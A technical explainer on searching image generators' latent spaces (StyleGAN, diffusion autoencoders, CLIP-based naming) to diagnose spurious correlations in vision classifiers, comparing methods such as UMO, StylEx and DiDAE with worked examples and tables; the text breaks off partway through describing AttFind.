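# Searching generative latent spaces for spurious correlations in vision models

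## The problem and the basic procedure

A vision model takes an image and returns a prediction, such as an object's class or outline, or the position of the eyes and mouth in a face. Engineers train these models on labelled images, and training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the label's meaning. Since about 2021, researchers have used image generators to look for such links. They search for the changes to an image that most alter the model's prediction, then work out what those changes are, so nobody has to name a suspected cue in advance.

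In *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a clear example of a spurious correlation between smiling and perceived gender. From CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, they selected images of 10,000 smiling men and 10,000 unsmiling women, but only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. They then trained a classifier on these images to predict perceived gender. When an edit removes a man's smile without changing his perceived gender, the classifier labels him a woman.

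The classifier in this case is the target model, the vision model under diagnosis. The target model can also be a segmentation model, which outlines objects, or a keypoint detector, which locates landmarks on a face. "Smiling" is an attribute, a visual property that people can name. The correlation is a planted bias because the researchers introduced it themselves, so anyone can check a diagnosis against a known answer.

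Removing the smile requires a second model, a generator, which turns a code (a list of numbers) into an image. The space of all its codes is its latent space. A direction is a vector that makes a similar kind of change, such as fading a smile or darkening hair, in many images when added to their codes. If $G$ is the generator, $s$ a code and $d$ a direction, then $G(s)$ is the original image and $G(s+d)$ is the edited one. Together they form a counterfactual pair. In the example, the pair shows the same man with and without his smile, and the target model gives the two images different labels.

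### Why an ordinary test set misses the fault

Developers normally judge a model on a test set, which is a set of labelled images held back from training. If the test set for the gender classifier comes from the same selection in the same proportions, the rule "smiling means male" gives the right answer for 20,000 of every 20,200 images, or 99 per cent. A model that uses only the mouth would therefore seem excellent.

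*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this situation as common. Validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so the score stays high through model selection and final evaluation, and falls only when the model is used in a setting where the cue changes or disappears. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. The paper's examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A pneumonia detector based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Neural networks tend to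 rely on whichever predictive cue is easiest to fit, such as a tag in the corner rather than the shape of a horse.

Better test data help reveal only the faults that somebody already suspects. With labels for expression, testers can score the smiling women separately and see the fault, but someone must first think of expression, then find and label the images. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, and a fault that depends on any other attribute will not show up in a breakdown of the scores. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, point out that people who audit face models think of legally protected attributes such as age, and may overlook hair length or the presence of children, which can also correlate with gender. The work starts again with every new kind of image. When Li and Xu ran their search on classifiers of objects and scenes, it identified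 fur shade as a biased attribute for cats and the number of beds for bedrooms, and a test team would probably not have labelled images by the number of beds.

### Why changing pixels does not help

A computer could instead find the weakness by altering the image until the prediction changes. Researchers have known how to do this for more than a decade. An adversarial example is a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, carefully computed perturbation and makes the model give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration of a network that recognises the panda in one picture but misses it in a second that looks identical to the human eye.

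Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe for the perturbation:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the model's training error on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The method computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the error, then shifts every pixel in its direction by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change how the image classifier GoogLeNet classified a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the small shifts add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they change the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

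The perturbation shows nothing a person can use to diagnose the model. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a simple logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. A perturbation large enough to see raised the error rate to 99 per cent. For this model, it is provably the most damaging perturbation of its size. They printed it and observed that a human would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

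Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. In their main experiment, they altered small photographs from a standard dataset until an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. The alterations were invisible to people, so the whole collection looks mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on it scored well on the original test set, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial images use no such features and only exploit blind spots in one particular model's weights. In both cases, people cannot identify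 a cue by looking at the altered image.

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if models use patterns people cannot perceive, any explanation forced into human-readable form hides part of what the model does. This is a limitation of the generator methods, which search for attributes people can name. They can find an attribute such as a smile but will miss non-robust features, so a search that finds no spurious correlations is no evidence that the model doesn't use such features.

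### One image or many

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest meaningful modification of an input that changes the model's outcome. For example, adding feathers to a fish makes the model classify it as a bird. A person can recognise this kind of change, unlike a pixel perturbation. Most methods, however, compute a separate counterfactual for each image, so each one explains a single decision. An auditor with a thousand of them must still work out whether the edits, such as a removed smile in one image and darker hair in the next, have anything in common.

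A direction is a single vector that can be added to every latent code. The flip rate measures its effect as the share of images whose predicted class changes when the direction is added. A high flip rate is evidence about the model, whereas a single flipped image may result entirely from peculiarities of that image. Sobieski and Biecek found that a direction computed from one image could flip a classifier's decisions across a whole dataset.

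A useful direction has to work on many images and make a change that people can see and describe, which is why the search uses a generator's codes instead of raw pixels. A pixel pattern can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports, for each of six networks, one fixed pattern of pixel changes that fools the network on most photographs. Adding the pattern to validation images that were not used to compute it changed the predicted label for 78 to 94 per cent of them, depending on the network. But the pattern is nearly invisible and has no content that anyone could report to the people who built the classifier.

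### From a code to an image

These methods use three kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The first, the generator, turns random codes into images, and the second learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. Training continues until the generated images are hard to detect. StyleGAN, the GAN these methods use most, first converts the random code into a set of "style" codes that control each layer of the generator. StyleSpace is the most fine-grained version of these codes. It has a separate number for each channel, and many of these numbers control a single visual property.

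In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses each training image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training also keeps the codes spread smoothly enough that a code drawn at random decodes to a plausible image, so the decoder can serve as the generator. The codes can be very short. Li and Xu used autoencoders with 10 numbers per code for small synthetic images, compared with 512 for the StyleGAN that generated their face images.

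A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Sobieski and Biecek describe a deterministic variant that can also run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would reproduce it. That noise can serve as a code for the image, but it has as many numbers as the image and is hard to search. A diffusion autoencoder avoids this problem by adding an encoder that puts the meaning of the image in a short vector, typically of 512 numbers, and leaves the fine detail to a noise map. In a portrait, changing the short vector can add or remove a moustache, while changing the noise map alone moves strands of hair or alters an earring.

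None of these models handles text, so the methods use CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map into the same vector space, so a picture of a smiling face ends up near the phrase "a smiling face". One can then compute the similarity between any image and any text.

### Search, name, verify

Wang and colleagues begin by searching for a vector that changes the target model's predictions. They start from a random vector, generate images with and without it, feed them to the target model, and adjust the vector, with penalties that keep the edit small and the subject of the picture the same. The generator and the target model stay fixed. They adjust the vector by following gradients through the target model, so they need white-box access, meaning the ability to compute those gradients. Sobieski and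 Biecek need only black-box access, meaning they see only the model's outputs.

The search returns a list of numbers and a set of counterfactual pairs, and the next step is to name what changed. A person can do this by looking at the pairs. Wang and colleagues use CLIP instead. They subtract the original image's CLIP vector from the edited image's, then compare the result with the difference that each candidate attribute makes to the CLIP vector of a text description. They report the attributes that match best.

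These two steps produce a hypothesis. One direction may change several attributes at once, which is called entanglement, and the name may then describe the most visible change while another change alters the prediction. Li and Xu, for example, found a lighting direction that also altered beards. CLIP can also choose a word that is close to the right one but not correct. The third step is therefore to verify that the target model responds to the named attribute itself. Wang and colleagues list only the search and the naming as stages of their method. They treat the checks as separate experiments, chiefly on planted biases such as the smile, which their method ranked first for the gender classifier. Verification should have equal standing when someone intends to act on a diagnosis, because a real audit has no planted bias to compare the result with.

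Li and Xu set out to replace a practice in which people guessed an attribute, collected and labelled images that varied in it, and compared the model's scores. Their method optimises a direction for an attribute that nobody has specified, and people then look at the generated images and name what changes, as ten volunteers did in their user study. In 2024 Wang and colleagues automated the naming as well with UMO (Unsupervised Model Diagnosis), in which a language model proposes candidate attributes and CLIP chooses among them. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still use a generator but study foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which developers build many specialised ones. Both try to split these models' internal codes into separate components of meaning before editing.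 *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks inside the target model. It maps which internal concepts feed into which others and picks out those that a class depends on even though they rarely accompany it in unbiased data, with examples from the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird".

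## Choosing the generator and its latent space

Searching a generator's latent space can only find cues that the generator can produce. The generator must also be able to vary each cue separately, because if an edit changes both the smile and the lighting, we can't tell which change affected the prediction.

The first condition failed badly in an experiment on retinal photographs. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary StyleGAN on these photographs and searched it for edits that would change the output of a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. They tried up to ten edits per image on 1,000 images, and the classifier's decision did not change for any of them. The classifier was at least 95 per cent accurate on its test set, so it was responding to something in the photographs. But the generator had learned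 to produce only retinas of the "healthy" class, so no edit could add a sign of disease. An auditor who relied on this search alone might have concluded that the classifier used no features worth reporting.

The second condition depends mostly on where in the generator the search makes its edits. A generator can have several latent spaces, and a step in one may change far more of the picture than a step in another.

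### W space and StyleSpace

Between the random code and the style codes, StyleGAN computes an intermediate vector $w$. The set of these vectors is W space. Each layer $l$ of the generator then computes its own style numbers from $w$ by a linear map and a constant:

$$s_l = A_l w + b_l$$

StyleSpace consists of the style numbers of all layers. A step $\Delta w$ in W space adds $A_l \Delta w$ to the styles of each layer $l$, whereas a step along one StyleSpace coordinate changes one channel in one layer. Every edit possible in W space is therefore also possible in StyleSpace, but most StyleSpace edits correspond to no step in W. This freedom lets a search change a mouth without changing the hair, but it also lets the search combine style numbers that never occurred together in training, and the resulting image may look wrong.

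Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman described StyleSpace in 2020 and used it to find coordinates for attributes they already had labels for. Wang and colleagues chose it for their search because it is better disentangled than the earlier spaces. The disentanglement is still imperfect, as Lang and colleagues showed in a test with human viewers. Each viewer saw two animations of one coordinate changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same coordinate, so guessing would be right half the time. With coordinates that Wu's method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN, viewers were right 91 per cent of the time for leaves, 85 per cent for perceived age and 78 per cent for perceived gender, but only 65 per cent for cats and dogs. When a second group described coordinates for faces and for cats and dogs in one to four words, their descriptions had a word in common for fewer than half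 of the coordinates.

Searching StyleGAN's latent space takes little compute. StyleGAN generates an image in a single pass, so gradients from the target model only need to go back through the generator once to reach the style values. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments, including those with diffusion models, on one GPU with 16 GB of memory.

### Two ways into a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model's starting noise is so hard to search, researchers have looked for a smaller place to make the edit.

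One candidate latent space is the bottleneck of the U-Net, the network that removes a little noise at each step. The bottleneck is the narrow middle layer through which the U-Net squeezes the image before expanding it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh reported in 2023 that this layer encodes the meaning of the image, and they proposed a way to edit it called Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process). As Wang and colleagues describe it, a small added network takes the U-Net's internal state during denoising as input and outputs a vector to add at the bottleneck. The search adjusts the weights of this small network. It therefore finds one rule for all images, but the vector added can differ between images and between denoising steps. The result is less fixed than a StyleSpace direction, and optimising it takes more computation because every trial image requires a full run of denoising.

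Wang and colleagues used Asyrp as their second generator alongside StyleGAN, and they say it limited their diffusion edits because its latent space "lacks full expressiveness". They don't quantify this limitation, so it's unclear which attributes Asyrp can't reach, and an auditor who relies on it alone can't list the cues the search might have missed.

The diffusion autoencoder offers a more convenient handle in its short semantic vector. To edit a photograph, Sobieski and Biecek encode it into this vector, $z_{sem}$, then run the denoiser backwards, with $z_{sem}$ as an extra input, to recover the noise map $z_T$. They move only the vector and decode again:

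$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{DAE}(z_{sem} + \alpha d,\; z_T)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. Because the noise map stays fixed, the fine detail mostly stays the same, but diagnosis cannot find a cue encoded in the noise map. Searching the short vector by gradients is also slow, because the gradient must pass back through the whole denoising sequence. Sobieski and Biecek avoid gradients through both the target model and the denoiser.

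Ordinary training of a diffusion autoencoder does not make each of the 512 numbers in the latent code stand for one attribute. Whether an edit changes only one attribute depends on its direction, and a direction chosen only because it changes the prediction tends to change several. For example, if a hair-colour classifier also responds to gender and make-up, the shortest path across its decision boundary changes all three.

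### Training the generator with the target model

Making the generator learn whatever the target model responds to directly addresses the retinal failure. Lang and colleagues do this in StylEx by training a StyleGAN together with an encoder while keeping the target classifier $C$ fixed. For each training photograph $x$, the encoder $E$ produces a vector $w$, and the procedure appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it. The generator computes its style numbers from this longer vector and uses them to produce a copy, $x'$. Because the classifier's output feeds into every style number, the styles are more likely to carry information about it.

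The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}$$

The first, $L_{adv}$, is the usual GAN penalty for images that a second network can tell from real ones, and $L_{reg}$ is a regularising term that StyleGAN already uses. The reconstruction loss $L_{rec}$ keeps the copy close to the original in its pixels, in a measure of perceived similarity, and in the code that the encoder assigns to it. The last part is new:

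$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\left[\,C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\,\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. $L_{cls}$ therefore penalizes the generator when the classifier's probabilities for the copy differ from those for the photograph. Suppose a copy of a diseased retina omits one small lesion. The first three losses barely increase, because few pixels are wrong and the picture still looks like a retina. But the classifier now labels the eye healthy, so $L_{cls}$ rises sharply.

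Lang and colleagues then counted how many of 1,000 randomly chosen images changed class when they altered up to ten attributes. The table gives the percentages for three set-ups. The first two use an ordinary StyleGAN but choose coordinates differently. The first uses Wu's method to find those whose values differ most between the classes, and the second uses StylEx's search to find those that most affect the classifier. The third adds the classifier to the generator's training.

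| Target model | Ordinary StyleGAN, Wu's selection | Ordinary StyleGAN, StylEx's search | StylEx's search and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, disease | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Leaves, sick or healthy | 14.6 | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Wild cats, species | 11.8 | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Faces, perceived age | 16.9 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Faces, perceived gender | 14.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

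For faces, the training adds less than one percentage point. An ordinary StyleGAN already draws glasses, moustaches and wrinkles, because its faces would not otherwise resemble the training photographs. The remaining difficulty is picking the right coordinates, and the rise from 14.3 to 82.7 per cent comes entirely from a better search. For retinas, the better search alone flips no classifications, and all of the improvement comes from the training. For leaves, the search adds about 44 percentage points and the training another 33. Lang and colleagues explain that the classes for retinas and leaves depend on subtle, localised features, which a GAN trained without the classifier is less likely to capture. Such a GAN can leave out a small spot and still produce a convincing leaf.

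The cat and dog results show why the flip rate should not be read as a measure of the generator's quality. Even with the special training, changing ten attributes flips the classification of only a quarter of the images, because cats and dogs differ in so many ways at once. Changing 40 attributes flips 94 per cent.

The special training also seems to help with separation. In the same viewer test, people identified StylEx's coordinates correctly 92 to 98 per cent of the time, and accuracy for cats and dogs rose from 65 to 93 per cent. Everyone who described the strongest coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses". But the search and the training both differ in this comparison, so it does not show how much the training contributed.

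The 100 per cent for retinas may be weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier loss sends gradients from the target model into the generator's weights, so in principle a generator could lower that loss with patterns that only that classifier responds to, as an adversarial example does. The viewer test guards against this because people had to see the change, but it covered only faces, leaves, and cats and dogs. For retinas, the evidence is the researchers' observation that the top attributes match known signs of the disease. Lang and colleagues also did not plant a bias in any of these classifiers, so the table shows that StylEx can reach features that an ordinary generator misses, but not how often it would expose a spurious one.

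StylEx also needs white-box access and a new generator for every target model. An auditor who compares five versions of a classifier must train five GANs, and a developer who then repairs the model needs a sixth to inspect the repaired version as carefully. Wang and colleagues give this extra training as a reason to use ready-made generators instead. The table suggests that ready-made generators lose very little for large attributes of faces. I would not expect the same for medical images, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Their experiments cover faces, pets and road scenes.

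### Sampled images, real images and several generators

A generator can supply its own test images, or an encoder can convert real photographs into codes. Wang and colleagues sample codes at random, which lets the search explore the whole latent space and requires no data. The original and edited images also come from the same code, so they differ only by the edit. But sampled faces have no labels. The search pushes the target model away from its first prediction, and if that prediction was wrong, the edit may simply correct it. Sampled images also reflect the generator's training data, including any correlations in it, and may look little like the images the target model will be used on.

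Using real photographs avoids these problems but introduces reconstruction error. If the encoder loses an earring and the search then removes a smile, a comparison with the original photograph shows two changes. DDIM inversion, the usual way to recover a photograph's noise for a diffusion model, smooths away fine detail. A newer method stores the noise that each denoising step needs to reproduce the photograph, so an unedited code returns the original almost exactly. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the newer method raised the share of edits that flipped the classifier from 44.5 to 53.0 per cent on celebrity faces, but DDIM inversion had a slightly higher share on simple synthetic images. Reconstruction can also be too faithful. With one of the paper's decoders, the noise code carried nearly the whole image, so the edit had little effect on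 the output.

Using more than one generator gives some protection against the quirks of each. Wang and colleagues diagnosed a cat-or-dog classifier separately with StyleGAN and with a diffusion model, using the same list of 88 candidate attributes. The two diagnoses agreed on the leading attributes, including eye colour, vertical pupils, dark fur and pointed ears. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one classifier, and two generators trained on similar photographs can miss the same attributes.

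Averaging can also lower a cue's rank. Wang and colleagues score each attribute by its mean match across the generators, so a cue that only one of two generators can produce loses about half its score. In one of their rankings, halving the first attribute's score of 0.127 would put it below the fifth, which scores 0.090. An auditor who wants to catch rare cues should therefore read each generator's list separately before combining them.

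### The diffusion autoencoders of 2026

DiDAE, a method described in two 2026 papers, is meant to avoid both the mixed directions of the ordinary diffusion autoencoder and StylEx's need for a separate generator for each target model. Bender and Morik presented the January paper, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, at a workshop. The October paper, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe as the fully extended version, revises the method and adds datasets and measurements. Where the figures differ, the October ones replace the earlier ones.

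An ordinary diffusion autoencoder trains its encoder and decoder together. DiDAE takes an existing foundation model such as CLIP as the encoder, freezes it, and trains only the decoder to draw images from the foundation model's vector $z$. It then describes $z$ with a dictionary, a list of directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, each with a coefficient $c_k$ that states how much of that direction an image contains. An edit changes one coefficient and leaves the others alone:

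$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k$$

The January version of the method flipped the sign of the coefficient or calculated the step needed to mirror the image across the classifier's boundary. Bender and Morik suspected that some of these steps left the region where the decoder produces good images. The October version moves the coefficient to the lowest or highest value found in a set of validation images.

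The dictionary can come from three sources, which differ in how much prior knowledge they require. If attributes are labelled, orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions that track the labels. These directions are clean, but they cover only attributes that somebody has thought of, so they are little help with an unsuspected cue. Without labels, singular value decomposition picks the directions along which the vectors vary most. On synthetic pictures of a square, it recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed horizontal with vertical position, because variance alone does not distinguish a pair of axes from the same pair rotated.

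The third source is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and uses only a few for each image. Bender and colleagues tested one on images that each contained about four of the thousand possible three-digit numbers. Switching off one coefficient removed one number and left its neighbours intact. They kept only the examples in which a second encoding confirmed this, so the result shows that clean edits occur but not how often.

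Their main benchmark used three classifiers with planted biases. The first classifies the brightness of the square, with background brightness as the planted cue. The second classifies celebrities as blond or not, with gender as the cue, and the third detects tumours in tissue images, with the hospital as the cue. The table compares DiDAE with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder and with SCE, a strong method that uses gradients to compute a separate edit for each image. Diversity is 0 when two edits of one image change the same mixture of the label attribute and the planted cue, and 100 when the two changes are at right angles. Sparsity is 100 when an edit changes only one of the two and 0 when it changes both equally.

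| Images | Method | Edits per second | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | DiDAE | 47.8 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| | Ordinary autoencoder | 57.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 73.3 | 84.0 |
| Blond hair | DiDAE | 14.3 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| | Ordinary autoencoder | 15.6 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Tissue | DiDAE | 0.35 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| | Ordinary autoencoder | 1.07 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
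| | SCE | 0.02 | 0.0 | 16.3 |

The abstract's claim of "up to 2000 times faster" holds for the squares, but on tissue DiDAE is about 17 times faster than SCE. The ordinary autoencoder is faster than DiDAE on all three, so the speed comes from not using gradients, and the dictionary provides the separation. The ordinary autoencoder's zeros on the squares only mean that it flipped no image.

DiDAE's strong separation on blond hair came from a test that favours it. Its dictionary came from the labels for blond hair and gender, and the model that measured the separation was trained on the same labels, a bias that Bender and colleagues acknowledge. Tissue is the only one of the three where the dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder without labels, which matches the position of an auditor who doesn't know the cue. DiDAE's diversity there was 7.9, but the decoder and the strength of the planted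 bias, among other things, also differed, and no method in the benchmark scored higher on diversity. Even so, clean separation of unnamed attributes in real images has yet to be shown.

The benchmark may also be unfair to Sobieski and Biecek's method. Bender and colleagues did not run it and used the ordinary autoencoder as a proxy, reasoning that both produce one direction per classifier. But Sobieski and Biecek also derive a set of perpendicular directions in addition to their main one, to get more varied edits.

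DiDAE's clearest practical advantage is that one decoder works for many target models. For ImageNet photographs, Bender and colleagues combined a public dictionary of 6,144 directions with a decoder whose main network has 1.24 billion parameters, and they have released the decoder. Each new target model needs only a simple linear approximation of its outputs, which takes seconds to fit, and the target model need not share the encoder's architecture or training. Edits are cruder on these varied photographs than on faces, and a direction for rail tracks often changed the composition of the whole scene. Specialised fields still need a capable decoder. One trained from scratch on 1,000 tissue patches could not produce usable tissue images, so Bender and colleagues adapted a model already trained on pathology images.

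With a frozen encoder, the limit seen in the retinal example shifts to what the encoder records. DiDAE can edit only what is in the foundation model's vector. The noise code holds the rest, such as pose, layout and texture, and it stays fixed. If a target model relies on a faint texture that CLIP doesn't encode, no dictionary over CLIP's vectors will contain it, however good the decoder is. StylEx's compute-heavy training pushes the generator to keep that kind of detail.

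## Searching for directions that change the prediction

After choosing a generator, an auditor looks for a direction in its latent space that changes the target model's predictions on many images. A latent code holds ten to thousands of numbers, so the auditor can't try every direction. Instead, the auditor needs a score for how strongly a direction affects the predictions and a way to find directions that score higher. White-box searches follow gradients to raise the score, while black-box searches test many edits to identify which ones affect the predictions.

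### Measuring movement along a line

Li and Xu represent the unknown attribute as a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space. A boundary for age, for example, would separate the codes of young faces from those of old faces. The boundary is the set of codes $z$ for which $w^\top z + o = 0$, where $w$ is a vector perpendicular to the boundary and $o$ is a number. Because an unknown attribute has no labels, the search starts with a random boundary and adjusts $w$ and $o$ according to the classifier's outputs.

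Each update starts with a random code $z$, which the procedure moves to the nearest point on the boundary:

$$z_0 = z - \frac{w^\top z + o}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

It then takes $N$ evenly spaced codes along $w$, some on each side of the boundary, and generates an image from each. If $\alpha_i$ is the distance of code $i$ from the boundary and $C$ is the classifier's probability for one class, the prediction for image $i$ is

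$$p_i = C\left(G\left(z_0 + \alpha_i \frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)\right)$$

The total variation loss measures how much the prediction changes from each image to the next:

$$L_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left|p_{i+1} - p_i\right|\right)$$

Larger changes give a lower loss. The search backpropagates this loss through the classifier and the generator, and updates only $w$ and $o$.

Suppose a row of five images gets the predictions 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.10. The prediction changes by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25 from one image to the next. The mean change is 0.2125, and the loss is about 1.55. A fall from 1.00 to 0.90 doesn't cross 0.5, so the predicted class stays the same, but Li and Xu still regard it as worth reporting because it shows that the classifier is sensitive to the change.

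However, a direction can have a low loss without having a steady effect. If the predictions were 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, every step would be 0.8 and the loss would fall to about 0.22. The search would rank this direction above the one in the example, although a person would find it much harder to interpret. When a prediction moves only one way, its steps add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, which cannot exceed 1. The mean step for five images is therefore at most 0.25 unless the prediction reverses direction.

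Such reversals seem to have happened in practice. Li and Xu tested the loss on SmallNORB, a set of small pictures of toys, using 20 images per row. A prediction that moves only one way across 20 images has a mean step of at most 0.053, but the directions found with the loss had a mean step of 0.15. If the classifiers' outputs ran from 0 to 1 and the measurement also used 20 images, the prediction changed by a total of 2.85 along an average row and must have gone up and down several times. The face experiments show no sign of reversals, since their mean step was 0.11 and the limit for their six images per row is 0.2.

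A large change in the prediction is also poor evidence that the search has found the right attribute. Li and Xu planted the biases in their toy classifiers, so they could measure the effect of the true cue. Moving along its direction changed the prediction by 0.06 per step on average, less than half the change along the directions that the search found. They think this is because the search finds directions that change both the planted cue and the attribute that the classifier is supposed to recognise, which affects the prediction more than changing either alone.

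They also measured the angle between each direction found and the direction of the planted cue. The cosine of this angle, ignoring its sign, is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. With the total variation loss alone, the average was 0.25 on the toys and 0.20 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes. Random directions in these 10-dimensional latent spaces would average about 0.26, so by this measure the loss alone did no better than chance. However, a direction with a low cosine can still change the planted attribute. In one example, from the version of the method with an added constraint, a direction with a cosine of only 0.13 visibly turned a car into a plane, which was the planted attribute.

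### One edit vector for every image

UMO, the method of Wang and colleagues, has a more specific aim than movement of any kind. It adds one edit vector $\Delta s$ to every sampled StyleSpace code $s_i$, which turns the image $x_i = G(s_i)$ into $\hat{x}_i = G(s_i + \Delta s)$. Training pushes the target model $f$ towards the opposite of its original prediction:

$$L_{target}(\hat{x}_i) = L_{CE}\left(f(\hat{x}_i),\; 1 - f(x_i)\right)$$

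Cross-entropy, $L_{CE}$, is the usual penalty for a predicted probability that differs from a target probability. Suppose the gender classifier gives an original face a probability of 0.9 of being male. The target for the edited face is one minus that, or 0.1. If the edit changes nothing, the loss is 2.08. It falls to 0.69 when the prediction reaches 0.5 and to 0.33 at the target. A prediction of 0.01 raises the loss to 0.47, so minimizing the loss moves the prediction toward 0.1 rather than as close to 0 as possible.

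The target also determines which images have the most influence. A face with an original prediction of 0.5 has a target of 0.5 and therefore no influence, while one at 0.99 has a target of 0.01 and a large influence. UMO therefore learns mostly from images that the model classifies with confidence. This is useful for diagnosis, because an edit that flips an uncertain prediction reveals little about the model.

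The full objective is

$$L(\Delta s) = \alpha L_{target} + \beta L_{CLIP} + \gamma L_{SSIM} + L_{reg}$$

with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 100$. The last three terms constrain the edit.

Other kinds of vision model need only a different target. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and UMO's target is the model's second most likely class at each pixel. A keypoint detector has no obvious opposite prediction, so Wang and colleagues apply a random transformation to the correct keypoints and train the edit to move the detector's output towards the transformed keypoints, measuring the distance by squared error.

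The search can be quick. Wang and colleagues tried it on two ordinary classifiers of CelebA faces, one for perceived age and one for big lips. Twenty-five optimisation steps were enough to flip each classifier's prediction on more than 99 per cent of the images.

### Several vectors trained together

A single edit vector cannot make every change that the target loss requires. For the gender classifier with the planted smile bias, for example, the vector must remove a smile to flip the prediction for a smiling man but add one to flip the prediction for an unsmiling woman. Because these edits are opposites, the search may instead find a weaker change that works for both images.

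Wang and colleagues train $k$ vectors at once to find several cues, which also removes the conflict. For each sampled image, they apply each vector separately, calculate the target loss for each result, and update only the vector that was most effective on that image. Suppose one random vector adds a trace of a smile and another removes one. The second is more effective on the image of the smiling man, so the update makes it better at removing smiles. The first is more effective on the image of the unsmiling woman, so it gets better at adding them, and the vectors specialise over many images.

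The printed pseudo-code mistakenly selects the vector with the largest target loss. A low loss marks success, so this would update the vector that did worst on the image. The paper's prose gives the intended rule, which is to select the vector with the smallest loss.

Wang and colleagues show results for four vectors on a classifier of perceived gender. One vector raised the contrast and changed the skin tone, another raised the exposure, a third added smiles and the fourth removed them. Different faces needed different edits to change the prediction, so a search with one vector would have missed some of these weaknesses. But the evidence is four example faces, and two of the four vectors changed smiling. An auditor looking for four separate cues may therefore need eight vectors.

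The selection rule has other weaknesses. A vector that starts with little effect may never be the best on any image, and so may never improve. The rule also considers only the target loss, so it can select a vector that flips the prediction by turning the man into a woman. The constraints then have to correct this during the update. Using more vectors also takes more compute, because each update generates $k$ edited images and runs the target model on all of them, although only the selected vector needs a gradient.

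For diffusion models, UMO trains $k$ of the small Asyrp networks in place of the $k$ vectors, with the same selection rule.

### Testing style coordinates one by one

AttFind, the search that StylEx uses in *Explaining in Style*, follows no gradients. It tests the coordinates of StyleSpace one at a time.

AttFind works on one class at a time. To find what makes a classifier label a face "young", it starts with images that the classifier labels "old" and proceeds as follows:

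1. For each image, shift one style coordinate up and generate the edited image, then shift it down and generate another. Record how much each edit raises the classifier's score for "young". Do this for every coordinate.
2. Average the results over all images, separately for each coordinate and each direction of change. Discard a coordinate for this round if shifting it up and shifting it down both raise the average score.
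3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. Remove every image whose score rose by more than a threshold $t$ when that coordinate changed. AttFind treats these images as explained.
5. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until no images are left or the list has $M$ coordinates.

The printed loop condition would carry on until both had happened, but the prose stops at whichever comes first.

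In symbols, the quantity that AttFind records for image $x$, coordinate $s$ and direction $d$ is

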